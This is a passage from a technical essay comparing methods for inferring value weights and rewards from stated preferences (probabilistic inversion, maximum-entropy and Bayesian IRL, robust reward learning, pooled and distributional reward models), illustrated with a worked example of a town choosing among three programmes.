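| Yes for health only | 0% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Yes for savings only | 0% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| No to both | 50% | 0% | 18% | 17% |

In the first town, people who care about health also care about savings. In the second, they don't. Probabilistic inversion gives the same answer for both towns, and this answer comes from the starting distribution. Each step of IPF multiplies everyone who gave the same answer to one question by the same factor. These factors cancel out in the odds ratio

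(yes to both × no to both)/(health only × savings only)

so it stays at 0.26, however the residents paired their answers. PARFUM uses the same shares and cannot recover the missing link either.

The fitted correlations can also differ from the starting ones without any evidence of a connection. Neslo derives a formula for two options with free utilities, starting from independent uniform distributions between 0 and 1. If a share a of the population prefers the first option to the second, the minimum-information solution has a correlation of

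(2a − 1)²/(2 + 4a(1 − a))

The fitted correlation between the values people place on the two options is 0 for an even split, 0.14 if 80% prefer the first option, and 0.5 if everyone does. But a single share does not determine whether people who value one option highly also value the other highly. If everyone prefers the first option, the true correlation could be anything from −1 to 1.

The published correlations in the disease study have the same weakness. Kurowicka and colleagues used 53 shares in the combined fit and reported nine means, nine variances and 36 correlations for the weights, 54 numbers in all. In the town, the shares of first choices did not determine even one mean. The starting distribution must therefore have helped determine many of the 54 numbers.

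The disease correlations also depend on a scale that no ranking can determine. The nine weights of a virtual expert did not have to add up to 1. Their average total was 4.07 in the fit to the second group and 3.20 in the combined fit. Dividing all nine weights of one virtual expert by 3 leaves that expert's rankings unchanged. The next table shows how four of the reported correlations would change if the analyst did this to a randomly chosen half of the virtual experts. The new values follow from the published means, variances and correlations.

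| Weights | Published correlation | After rescaling half the virtual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage (animals) and mortality | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Speed of spread between animals and economic damage (animals) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Speed of spread between humans and economic damage (humans) | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Mortality and economic damage (humans) | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Both sets of correlations fit the experts' rankings equally well. The analyst could remove this ambiguity by scaling each virtual expert's weights to add up to 1 before calculating the correlations, but the ambiguity from the missing links would remain. Even if the analyst knew each expert's weights exactly, a correlation among 11 people would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These correlations therefore give little support to the suggestion that some experts were thinking mainly of farms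 and others mainly of hospitals.

Researchers can check how much the result depends on the starting distribution by repeating the fit with a different one, such as one in which the weights on health and savings are strongly correlated. If the fitted correlation changes, the shares do not determine it. A more thorough check is to find the highest and lowest correlations among all the distributions that fit the shares, as with the mean weight in the town.

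It would be better to fit each person's answers together. In the example with three weights, the analyst could treat the two answers as a single answer with four possible values and fit all four shares, which would distinguish the two towns. But the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of questions and items. Seven diseases have 5,040 possible orders, so 11 experts who rank five such groups will almost certainly give 11 different sets of answers, and hardly any randomly drawn weights will reproduce one of those sets in full. As a compromise, the analyst could fit joint answers only for selected pairs of questions.

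Neslo considered a more direct approach, which was to find the region of all weights that would produce each person's ranking, combine these regions across the panel, and spread a uniform distribution over the result. He judged it feasible but preferred to fit shares, because the method also had to handle people who contradict themselves. No weights reproduce all of such a person's answers, so that person's region is empty. Allowing each answer a small chance of error would avoid this and let the analyst fit each person's answers together.

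## How each method chooses among weights that fit equally well

The town residents' first choices are consistent with any mean weight on health from 0.40 to 0.78. Probabilistic inversion gives 0.59, and the logit with two types gives 0.67. Each method needs a rule for choosing one solution, and that rule adds information the residents did not give.

### What the starting distribution decides

Probabilistic inversion rescales the starting density on each interval of w but keeps its shape there. Du and colleagues write that their algorithms need no intelligent steering apart from the choice of the initial sample, but in the town that choice determines how the weights of the 60 residents who chose A are distributed between 0.6 and 1.

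Suppose the analyst expects residents to care more about health than about money and starts from the density 2w instead of a uniform one. The probability that w lies below a point t is then t², so the predicted shares are 0.16 for C, 0.20 for B and 0.64 for A.

| First choice | Predicted share | Target share | New density | Average w in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.16 | 0.3 | 3.75w | 0.267 |
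| B | 0.20 | 0.1 | w | 0.507 |
| A | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.875w | 0.817 |

The shares still match exactly, but the mean weight is now 0.3 × 0.267 + 0.1 × 0.507 + 0.6 × 0.817 = 0.62. A's average utility equals the mean weight, so it rises from 0.59 to 0.62, while B's stays at 0.60. An analyst who recommends the programme with the highest average utility would recommend B after a uniform start and A after this one.

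Predictions about new programmes also depend on the starting density. Programme E, for example, scores 0.8 on both attributes. The uniform start predicts that 30% of residents prefer A to E, and the density 2w predicts 34%. The first choices are consistent with any share from 0 to 60%.

Relative information cannot show which starting density is better. It is 0.088 for the solution from the uniform density and 0.081 for the solution from the density 2w, because the predictions from 2w were slightly closer to the response shares. But the two solutions differ only in how residents are distributed within the intervals, and the analyst has no data on that.

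### Uniform in which parameter?

A starting distribution that is uniform in one parameter is generally not uniform in another, so a uniform start is not neutral. If w² is uniform between 0 and 1, for example, then w has the density 2w. A more natural alternative is to draw one raw weight for health and another for savings, both uniformly between 0 and 1, and divide each by their sum. This makes values of w near one half more common, and each programme then gets exactly a third of the predicted first choices.

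| Starting distribution | Mean w after fitting | Highest average utility | Prefer A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| w uniform | 0.59 | B | 30% |
| Raw weights uniform, then rescaled | 0.58 | B | 22.5% |
| Density 2w (favours health) | 0.62 | A | 34% |
| Density 2(1 − w) (favours savings) | 0.54 | B | 15% |

An analyst with no reason to favour either attribute could require a starting point that stays the same when health and savings are swapped. This requirement rules out the last two rows but not the first two, whose results for E differ by 7.5 percentage points.

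The difference is greater if the analyst starts with uniform utilities instead of uniform weights, as Neslo does in models without attributes. Suppose each programme's utility is an independent draw between 0 and 1. The highest of three such draws averages 0.75, and the other two average 0.375. After fitting, A's average utility is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.60.

| | Uniform weight | Uniform utilities |
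|---|---|---|
| Average utility of A | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Average utility of B | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Average utility of C | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Prefer B to C | 70% | 40% |

Both distributions reproduce the first choices, but B is the best programme under the first model and the worst under the second. This is partly because the second model ignores the scores, which give B a utility of 0.6 for everyone. An analyst who claims to know nothing about utilities therefore makes quite different assumptions from one who claims to know nothing about weights.

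A uniform starting distribution becomes more restrictive as the number of attributes grows. If nine weights add up to 1 and every combination is equally likely, the chance that a given weight exceeds t is (1 − t)⁸. Only 3.5% of candidates give more than half of the total to one attribute, and about one in 11 million gives more than 90% to one. Morris and colleagues found that about half the people choosing among homes with nine attributes relied on a single attribute. A random sample of a million candidates would probably contain no weights like theirs, and reweighting the sample cannot add any.

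The problem comes from choosing a uniform starting density, not from relative information itself. If the analyst rewrites w as w² and converts the starting density to match, the solution is the same distribution expressed in terms of w². But a density that is uniform in w is not uniform in w².

### Assumed families and penalties

Preference learning usually assumes a family of distributions and chooses the member with the highest likelihood, so it needs no explicit starting distribution. Suppose the analyst assumes that w has a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1, and that people choose without error. Only one beta distribution then reproduces all three shares exactly, with parameters of about 0.51 and 0.29. Under this distribution, the mean weight is 0.64, so A has the highest average utility, and 48% of residents prefer A to E.

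Only one beta curve fits the residents' answers perfectly, but those answers don't determine the whole distribution. The curve rises steeply towards both ends, so it places many of A's supporters close to w = 1. This concentration comes from the beta formula, and no resident's answer supports it.

The choice of family can also affect correlations. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the first of two options with free utilities, and that the starting distribution has independent normal utilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All four solutions in the next table reproduce the 80%.

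| Allowed distributions | Correlation | Relative information |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Normal | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Normal, no correlation | 0 | 0.30 |
| Normal, no correlation, standard deviations of 1 (Thurstone C) | 0 | 0.35 |

Each extra restriction moves the solution further from the start. Neslo presents the third row as the best normal solution, but misses the second row because the derivation uses the square of the correlation where the variance of a difference requires the correlation itself. Despite this error, the general point holds. With uniform starting utilities, the relative information is again 0.19 if the utilities may be correlated and about 0.3 if they must be independent. Assuming independence therefore adds a good deal here, although it is often seen as the assumption that adds least.

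Regularisation adds a penalty to the likelihood, often proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose a logit has only one comparison to fit, in which 70% choose A over C. The data fix the difference between the coefficients on health and savings at ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 but do not determine their sum. A very small penalty selects 0.42 for health and −0.42 for savings, because this pair has the smallest sum of squares. The analyst would conclude that residents dislike saving money. If the coefficients cannot be negative, the same penalty selects 0.85 and 0, and residents appear indifferent to savings. A squared penalty has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero, like the one Bou and colleagues used for language models.

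### Priors over rewards

In Bayesian IRL, the prior determines the relative probability of rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. If one resident always picks A and never makes errors, the likelihood is the same for every w above 0.6. The posterior is then the prior restricted to that range, with a mean of 0.80 for a uniform prior and 0.82 for a prior with density 2w.

If the analyst computes such a posterior for each of the 100 residents, using the starting distribution as the prior, the average of these posteriors is exactly the minimum-information solution from probabilistic inversion. An analyst who uses probabilistic inversion is therefore treating each resident as a random draw from the people in the starting distribution who would have given the same answer.

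Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method can use a prior that is uniform over all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that this prior can make some policies more likely than others before the analyst has observed anything. Similarly, in the town example, a uniform prior on w makes A and C twice as likely as B. Lazzati and Metelli propose a bounded set of rewards in which all the relevant policies are equally likely, and then average the rewards in that set that fit the observed behaviour.

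Giving every policy an equal chance does not settle the answer, though, because once the analyst knows the policy, only the distribution among the rewards that explain it matters. In the town example, a starting distribution that gave each programme a third of first choices and was flat within each of the three intervals would lead to the same solution as a uniform w.

For an expert who always acts optimally, the average reward in each state the expert visits is, after rescaling, 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. For a maximum-entropy expert who can reach every state, the average reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses the same logarithm as a convenient representative of all the rewards that fit, and shows how a normalisation can select a unique reward.

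These rewards are good for imitation but give little information about the expert's purpose. With γ at 0.9 and β at 1, the official chose the pilot over the small scheme 60% of the time. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives rewards of −0.51 for the pilot, −0.92 for the small scheme and 0 for the full scheme that follows the pilot. If γ falls to 0.4, a planner with these rewards will still favour the pilot, although the official would favour the small scheme. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where the arrow actions changed direction in the new environment, the average reward likewise led to policies that favoured repeating the expert's actions.

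### The same principle in two places

Maximum-entropy IRL also minimises relative information. If q is a distribution over N possibilities, its relative information with respect to the uniform distribution is

I(q|uniform) = ln N − entropy of q

so the distribution with the highest entropy is the one closest to uniform. The two methods differ in what they distribute probability over.

| | Probabilistic inversion | Maximum-entropy IRL |
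|---|---|---|
| Probability is spread over | Hidden weights | Observable behaviour |
| The solution must match | Response shares | Average attribute totals |
| Usual start | Uniform over weights | Uniform over behaviours |
| Form of the solution | Start × one factor per answer | Start × exp(weights × attribute totals) |
| Value weights are | The quantities that vary | The multipliers that enforce the averages |

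In probabilistic inversion, the factors that enforce the constraints, such as the factor of 1.5 for A in the town, are only a means of calculation. In maximum-entropy IRL, the corresponding numbers are the value weights themselves. This is why maximum-entropy IRL finds one set of weights for everyone, while probabilistic inversion finds a distribution over weights.

When the analyst matches both average scores in the town, only one set of shares is possible, so maximizing entropy has no effect. If the analyst records only the average health score of 0.66, B's share could be anything from 0 to 85%. Maximum entropy gives 33%, and its solution matches that of the best logit with one shared weight.

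Here too, the answer depends on what counts as one possibility, as in the blue bus example. If the analyst lists B twice, perhaps because two contractors could run it, and again matches only the health average, B's predicted share rises from 33% to 50%.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the later version of the method, which handles uncertain effects, the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Boularias, Kober and Peters, in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the starting point explicit by minimising relative entropy with respect to the trajectories of a baseline policy. This baseline has the same role as the starting distribution in probabilistic inversion, except that an analyst can observe a policy in action but not a distribution of weights.

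### The argument over minimum information

The main argument for minimum information is that it is conservative. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) argues that people should not change their minds unless new information forces them to. Moving A's supporters towards w = 1 would mean assuming something about them that no answer supports.

Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, offer a more formal defence. They require equivalent descriptions of a problem to lead to the same answer. Their example is estimating how many people are in each room of a building. If someone learns only how many people are on each floor, the share of the first floor's total that they assign to each room should not depend on whether that total is 5 or 7. In the town, the three intervals correspond to the floors and the values of w to the rooms, so this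 is the rule that rescales each interval as a whole.

The starting distribution is the rule for dividing a floor's total among its rooms. The argument establishes that the analyst needs one, but it determines which one only if the rooms are interchangeable, in which case the distribution must be uniform. Values of w are not interchangeable in any obvious way, since "uniform" can mean different things for them.

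Mathematicians also dispute whether such arguments single out relative information. Shore and Johnson gave the first well-known set of axioms in 1980, but Uffink showed in 1995 that a whole family of measures, named after Alfréd Rényi, satisfies them. *Maximum Entropy* argues against this that a proper requirement of consistency for independent systems leaves only relative information. Trésor and colleagues accept Uffink's criticism and reach the same measure by adding another requirement, about how the answer behaves when the analyst reweights the underlying possibilities.

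The choice of measure matters only when there are several questions, and it usually matters less than the choice of starting distribution. Even with several questions, its effect can be modest. In Neslo and Cooke's example with ten virtual stakeholders, the group that picks option 3 both times has a total probability of 0.145 with relative information and 0.163 with the Rényi measure of order 2.

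*Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) questions whether Shore and Johnson's derivation should make anyone more confident in maximum entropy. An axiomatic proof justifies a method only to people who accept the axioms, and people who doubt the method may doubt the axioms too.

A more practical objection to maximum entropy is that its answer depends on how the analyst describes the problem. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller consider an object we know nothing about. If we distinguish only colourful from not colourful, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and each colour may be present or absent, seven of the eight possible combinations are colourful, so the probability becomes 7/8.

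They prove that this is not unique to maximum entropy. Any method that ignores irrelevant information and never depends on the description can draw essentially no conclusions beyond those that follow logically from the data. Such a method could report only the whole range of possible values for the mean weight in the town. Analysts who want a single number must therefore accept some dependence on the description. They can reduce it by deciding which changes of description should not matter, such as swapping health and savings, and choosing a method that those changes do not affect.

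Whether to change the starting distribution as little as possible also depends on where it came from. Doing so makes sense if it came from an earlier survey in a similar town, but there is little reason to preserve the details of a uniform distribution that the analyst chose for convenience.

### Planning for the worst case

The analyst can also keep all the solutions, instead of choosing one, and look for a decision that works reasonably well whichever is true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this approach for reward functions. Each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or a comparison, is treated as a constraint on the true reward, and the rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. Given the possible decisions and the loss each would cause under each reward, the method chooses the decision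 whose largest loss across the feasible set is smallest.

They point out that most existing methods instead take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were correct, without estimating how much worse the plan could be if that reward is wrong. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* likewise keeps a set of feasible rewards when two players' behaviour in a game does not determine a single reward.

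In the town, suppose the loss is the difference in average utility between the best programme and the chosen one. A's average utility could be anything from 0.40 to 0.78, B's is 0.60, and C's is 1 minus A's.

| Choice | Largest loss given first choices | Largest loss if 30% also prefer A to E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The robust choice is B, by a small margin. Its largest loss is 0.18, which measures how poorly the first choices inform this decision. The additional question about E reduces that loss to 0.12. Lazzati and Metelli warn that the smallest worst-case loss may still be too large to accept, in which case the analyst must collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

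The robust estimate of the mean weight is the middle of its range, 0.59, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.19. The robust estimate of the share who prefer A to E is 30%. A uniform start gives the same two numbers, because a uniform density puts the average of each interval at its midpoint. This agreement is a better reason to use a uniform start in the town than any claim that it is neutral, although it depends on measuring errors in units of w.

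A robust estimate need not be a possible value of w. Suppose the analyst knows that a resident cares about only one attribute but doesn't know which one, so w is either 0 or 1. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which cannot be the resident's weight.

In their paper on average rewards, Lazzati and Metelli call worst-case planning potentially too conservative and often hard to compute. For general reward functions, it also requires an arbitrary limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the largest loss is infinite. Value weights that are positive and add up to 1 don't need such a limit.

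### Sampling all compatible weights

Decision analysts have developed similar methods for helping one decision-maker rank alternatives. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) describes two of them. One of these, robust ordinal regression, uses every value function that agrees with the decision-maker's stated preferences. An alternative is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under all these functions, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one.

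If a resident's first choice is A, w must be above 0.6, and A is then necessarily preferred to C. Either of A and E is possibly preferred to the other.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) draws a large sample of compatible weights and counts how often each result occurs. The rank acceptability index is the share of sampled weights that put an alternative in a given place. If the resident has stated no preferences and all values of w are equally likely, the indices are as follows.

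| Programme | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The pairwise winning index is the share of weights under which one alternative beats another. For the resident who chose A, the index for A against E is 50% if w is uniform above 0.6, and 56% if the density of w is proportional to w over the same range. The index therefore depends on the assumed distribution as well as on the resident's choice, as do the solutions of probabilistic inversion.

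According to Arcidiacono and colleagues, analysts usually give all compatible weights the same probability, or sometimes assume a truncated normal distribution. They propose deriving the probabilities from the decision-maker's preferences instead, by finding a reference value function that represents these preferences and giving other functions less probability the further they are from it. An earlier method by Corrente and colleagues also allows hesitant statements, such as "I have a certain tendency to prefer a to b", but it can give very different probabilities to nearly identical functions. The newer procedure avoids this by assuming that probability declines smoothly with distance from the reference function, which is another rule for choosing among solutions.

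### When every solution agrees

This ambiguity doesn't affect a decision if every compatible solution supports it. To check, the analyst finds the smallest and largest possible difference in value between two options over all the distributions that fit. If both have the same sign, the same option is preferred whichever distribution the method selects.

In the town, B's average utility exceeds C's by between 0 and 0.38, so C is never the better choice by this standard. The difference between A and B ranges from −0.20 to 0.18, so the choice between them depends on the rule for choosing among compatible distributions. If the town decides by majority vote, A beats each of the other programmes under every compatible distribution, with at least 60% of residents preferring it.

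The check covers only the uncertainty from different weights fitting the answers equally well, and assumes the shares and the model are correct. If the true lower limit for the mean weight were 0.37, one standard error below the estimate, C's average utility could be as high as 0.63 and exceed B's.

Computing the limits is also safer than relying on a sample. With nine attributes, one option might score higher under all of a million random sets of weights, while a person who cares about only one attribute prefers the other.

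## What each method does when stakeholders disagree

Of the town's 100 residents, 60 chose programme A, 10 chose B and 30 chose C. An analyst can read these answers as evidence that residents have different weights, or as error-prone reports of one weight they all share. The fitted weights depend heavily on which reading the method assumes, and that assumption can also change which programme the analyst recommends.

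### Spread that stays and spread that shrinks

The spread in w from probabilistic inversion describes differences between people, so it doesn't shrink as the panel grows, whereas the posterior from a Bayesian model with one shared w does shrink. The table shows the standard deviation of w under each approach if the response shares stay the same. Both start from a uniform distribution over w, and the Bayesian model uses a logit with a known scale of 2 for the answers.

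| Residents | Probabilistic inversion | Bayesian with one shared w |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.007 |

The Bayesian posterior centres on 0.75. With 10,000 residents it would be very narrow, even though the model predicts first-choice shares of 47%, 35% and 17% when the actual shares are 60%, 10% and 30%. A narrow posterior is therefore no evidence that people agree.

Butler, Jakeman and Wildey (2017), in *A Consistent Bayesian Formulation for Stochastic Inverse Problems Based on Push-forward Measures*, compare the two calculations directly. Both multiply a prior density by a factor:

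matching a distribution: prior × observed density of the output / density the prior predicts for that output

ordinary Bayesian updating: prior × likelihood of the data / constant

The first line is the rescaling formula from probabilistic inversion. The second line uses the same divisor for every parameter value, so it cannot correct for outputs that are too common under the prior.

In one example, a parameter λ is uniform between −1 and 1, the model's output is λᵖ, and the observed outputs have a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.1. Matching reproduces this distribution, while ordinary Bayesian inference treats 0.25 as a single measurement whose error has standard deviation 0.1. If p is 1, the prior makes all outputs equally likely and the two methods agree. If p is 5, more than half of the values of λ give outputs between −0.05 and 0.05. Matching still puts only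 2% of outputs in that range, as in the observed distribution, but the ordinary posterior puts about 24% there because its predictions combine the observed distribution with the prior's.

Butler and colleagues conclude that the methods solve different problems. They recommend matching when the aim is to reproduce a known distribution. They recommend ordinary updating when the prior is more reliable than the data, because matching ignores the prior on everything the data cover. By this standard, matching makes sense for response shares from a large panel but less sense for shares from 11 experts.

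An analyst using probabilistic inversion can still report uncertainty by drawing new panels at random from the real one and refitting the model to each. In the town, the mean weight of 0.59 would vary by about 0.03 between panels of 100 and 0.003 between panels of 10,000.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Neslo and Cooke want the analyst to stop at the distribution, because they do not think a group has a utility function. They argue that observation can change people's probabilities but has no comparable effect on their utilities. For example, a programme's results can settle a disagreement about whether it works, but not one about how much health is worth in money.

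Cooke adds that majority preferences can form a cycle, as with the three composers in the earlier example. An individual with such preferences could never settle on one composer. The town's majority preferences cannot form a cycle, because each resident's ranking follows from a position on a single line between savings and health. With three or more attributes, cycles become possible.

Even so, Neslo and Cooke like that a linear model makes averages easy to calculate, since the mean utility of any option follows from the group's mean weights, and they report average scores for the health states. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the average for an actual person's preferences, but it means that their method also produces a single number per option when somebody needs one.

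### Respondents who contradict themselves

Neslo and Cooke dropped people who answered inconsistently from most of their analysis. This improves the fit, but it can also remove one side of a disagreement, because people who care little about a choice are more likely to reverse it.

Suppose 40 residents have a w of 0.9 and 60 have a w of 0.45, and all of them choose between A and C by a logit with a scale of 10. The analyst asks everyone twice and drops those who change their answer. Almost none of the 40 change their answer, but about 24 of the 60 do. The screening removes some error, but it also turns a majority with a mild preference into a minority, because the share of residents who lean towards savings falls from 60% of the panel to 48%.

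People can also look inconsistent because they are considering something the attributes leave out, as some of the ecosystem experts may have done. Excluding such people removes dissent that could have revealed a fault in the model.

Cooke suggests asking respondents again when their answers are inconsistent. In his invented data on six cars, 4 of the 10 respondents have three or more circular triads, in which they prefer car A to B, B to C, and C to A, so their answers could be random. Dropping all four would change no car's share of wins by more than 5 percentage points. With a real panel, the analyst can easily check the effect of inconsistent respondents by fitting the model with and without them, and should report both results if they differ.

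### One reward for everybody

When developers pool everyone's comparisons into one reward model, its scores rank options by Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). An option's Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule, is its average chance of winning a comparison. The proof assumes that all pairs are equally common in the data. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Since an option with a higher score always has more predicted wins, it also has more actual wins.

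The Borda count reflects how many people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. A few need this information to find out whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grants has a higher average utility but a lower Borda count than omitting them, so training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to omit them.

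Except with some unusual distributions, pooling does rank options in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The town fails this condition because everyone gives B the same utility, while opinions about A vary widely. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. They consider average utility a debatable goal, though, since it can give a lot of power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

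The Borda count also rewards false answers. In the uniform-start solution for the town, A wins 60% of comparisons with B and 65% with C, so its Borda count is 0.625, compared with 0.55 for B. If C's 30 supporters falsely claim to prefer B to C, B's count rises to 0.70 and B overtakes A, the programme those supporters like least. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of strategic labelling among the failures that reward models inherit from the Borda count.

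Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without giving the model the criterion behind each choice. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

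| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the level that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below, so it penalises responses that some annotators would strongly reject. Using it roughly halved the pooled model's failure rate and slightly reduced accuracy. The estimated distributions also showed that the data mixed two kinds of annotator. In a version with normal distributions, the text of the responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on each kind separately, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The rest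 of the variation includes people's hesitation as well as their disagreement, and single answers are not enough to separate the two.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical user" and calculate how badly optimizing it can serve real users. Their measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility a given method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. They assume that all users have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose according to a Bradley-Terry model with the same scale β.

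Some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose 20% of users value option X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses X, and the majority rejects it 62% of the time, so every comparison splits almost 50–50. With one comparison per user, no method can distinguish X from the other options, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

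An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps this loss as small as possible. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the town, it would always choose A, which a majority prefers to each of the other two programmes. The table shows the limits on distortion that Gölz and colleagues derived for two values of β.

| | β = 5 | β = 10 |
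|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user: at least | 2.5 | 5 |
| Nash learning: at most | 2.5 | 5 |
| Pooled reward: at most | 6.4 | 25 |

These limits for the pooled reward apply when training can move the language model to any response. In practice, developers keep the model close to its original behaviour, which can make the loss far greater. Suppose β is 10 and nearly all users value X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, but one in 4,000 values Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Almost all comparisons in the data are with Z. X and Y nearly always lose to Z, but the minority gives Y slightly more wins, so the pooled reward ranks Y above X. If the original model hardly ever produces Z and training cannot move it far enough to change that, training will steer it to Y, although X's average utility is 400 times as high. Nash learning keeps its guarantee even when the model must stay close to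 its original behaviour.

Both examples are deliberately extreme. The theorems prove that pooling offers weak guarantees, but they don't measure how much users of any existing model have lost.

### Clusters and personal rewards

The analyst can fit several rewards instead of one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) divides people into clusters, each with its own value weights and policy. It assumes that people agree on what each value means, for example which actions count as safe, and disagree only about its importance.

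Their algorithm assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best reproduce that person's comparisons, adjusts the weights and the shared meanings to fit the new clusters, and repeats. While it learns the policies, people also compare examples of the resulting behaviour. Adding clusters fits individuals better, but the clusters may differ little from one another, so the algorithm balances accuracy against distinctness.

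The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 agents had five different sets of weights. The algorithm found four or five clusters, and their weights correctly predicted 96.8% of the agents' new comparisons, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method that did not look for clusters. In a driving task, 28 agents had 14 sets of weights for speed of arrival, safety and comfort. The algorithm found four to six clusters and predicted 90.8% of comparisons correctly. A few clusters can therefore represent many different people with a modest loss of accuracy, at least when the linear model is true and everyone means the same thing by each value. Real groups may disagree about what counts as safe, and that disagreement could look like a difference in weights.

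Other researchers learn a separate reward function for each user. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, some represent each user of a language model by a learned list of numbers. Separate reward functions avoid averaging across people, but one person usually supplies few answers, so a precise estimate must rely on what the analyst assumes about other people.

Both approaches work best when people can receive different outcomes, as when a chatbot answers two users differently. The town, however, has to choose one programme for everyone.

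### Giving each group its share

A system that makes many choices can also divide them between groups. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for policies that choose each option about as often as people rank it first. The simplest such rule picks a person at random and follows that person's first choice. In the town, it would choose A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%.

This rule depends on the share of people who rank each option first, which pairwise comparisons do not determine. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on that share. People who rank an option first prefer it in every pair, so their share cannot exceed the option's lowest share of support in any pair. The policy gives each option a probability proportional to that limit.

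| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Support in the option's worst pair | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Probability under the policy | 46% | 31% | 23% |

B gets three times its share because many residents rank it second, and the comparisons cannot show that few rank it first. The other two groups still get 77% of their shares.

The policy is also harder to manipulate than the Borda count. If C's supporters again claim to prefer B, C's limit falls to zero and the probabilities become 60% for A and 40% for B. The expected utility of a supporter with a w of 0.2 would fall from 0.46 to 0.36, so they would no longer benefit from lying.

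Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every group a share and also always choose an option that beats all others by majority. Their policy has a parameter that adjusts the balance between these aims. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, measuring how often people preferred the policy's choice to a random film and what fraction of its proportional share the worst-served group received.

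| Method | Preferred to a random film | Worst-served group's fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional policy | 60% | 0.49 |

The gain in fairness was smaller with a language model. When the researchers trained one to name favourite colours in proportion to simulated people's preferences, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under a standard method. Proportionality also counts only first choices. For a single decision like the town's, it means holding a lottery with a 23% chance of choosing C, although 70% of residents prefer B to C.

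### Choosing one programme for the town

Choosing a programme from a weight distribution also requires a rule for weighing one resident against another. The next table applies several such rules to the uniform-start solution.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 60% | 10% | 30% | A |
| Majorities won against the other two | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.325 | A |
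| Average utility | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.41 | B |
| Utility of the worst-off resident | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | B |

A wins the votes because 60 residents prefer it to B, but they gain only 0.2 each on average from having A instead of B. B's 10 supporters lose 0.1 each on average, and C's 30 supporters lose 0.4. In total, A's supporters gain 12 and the others lose 13.

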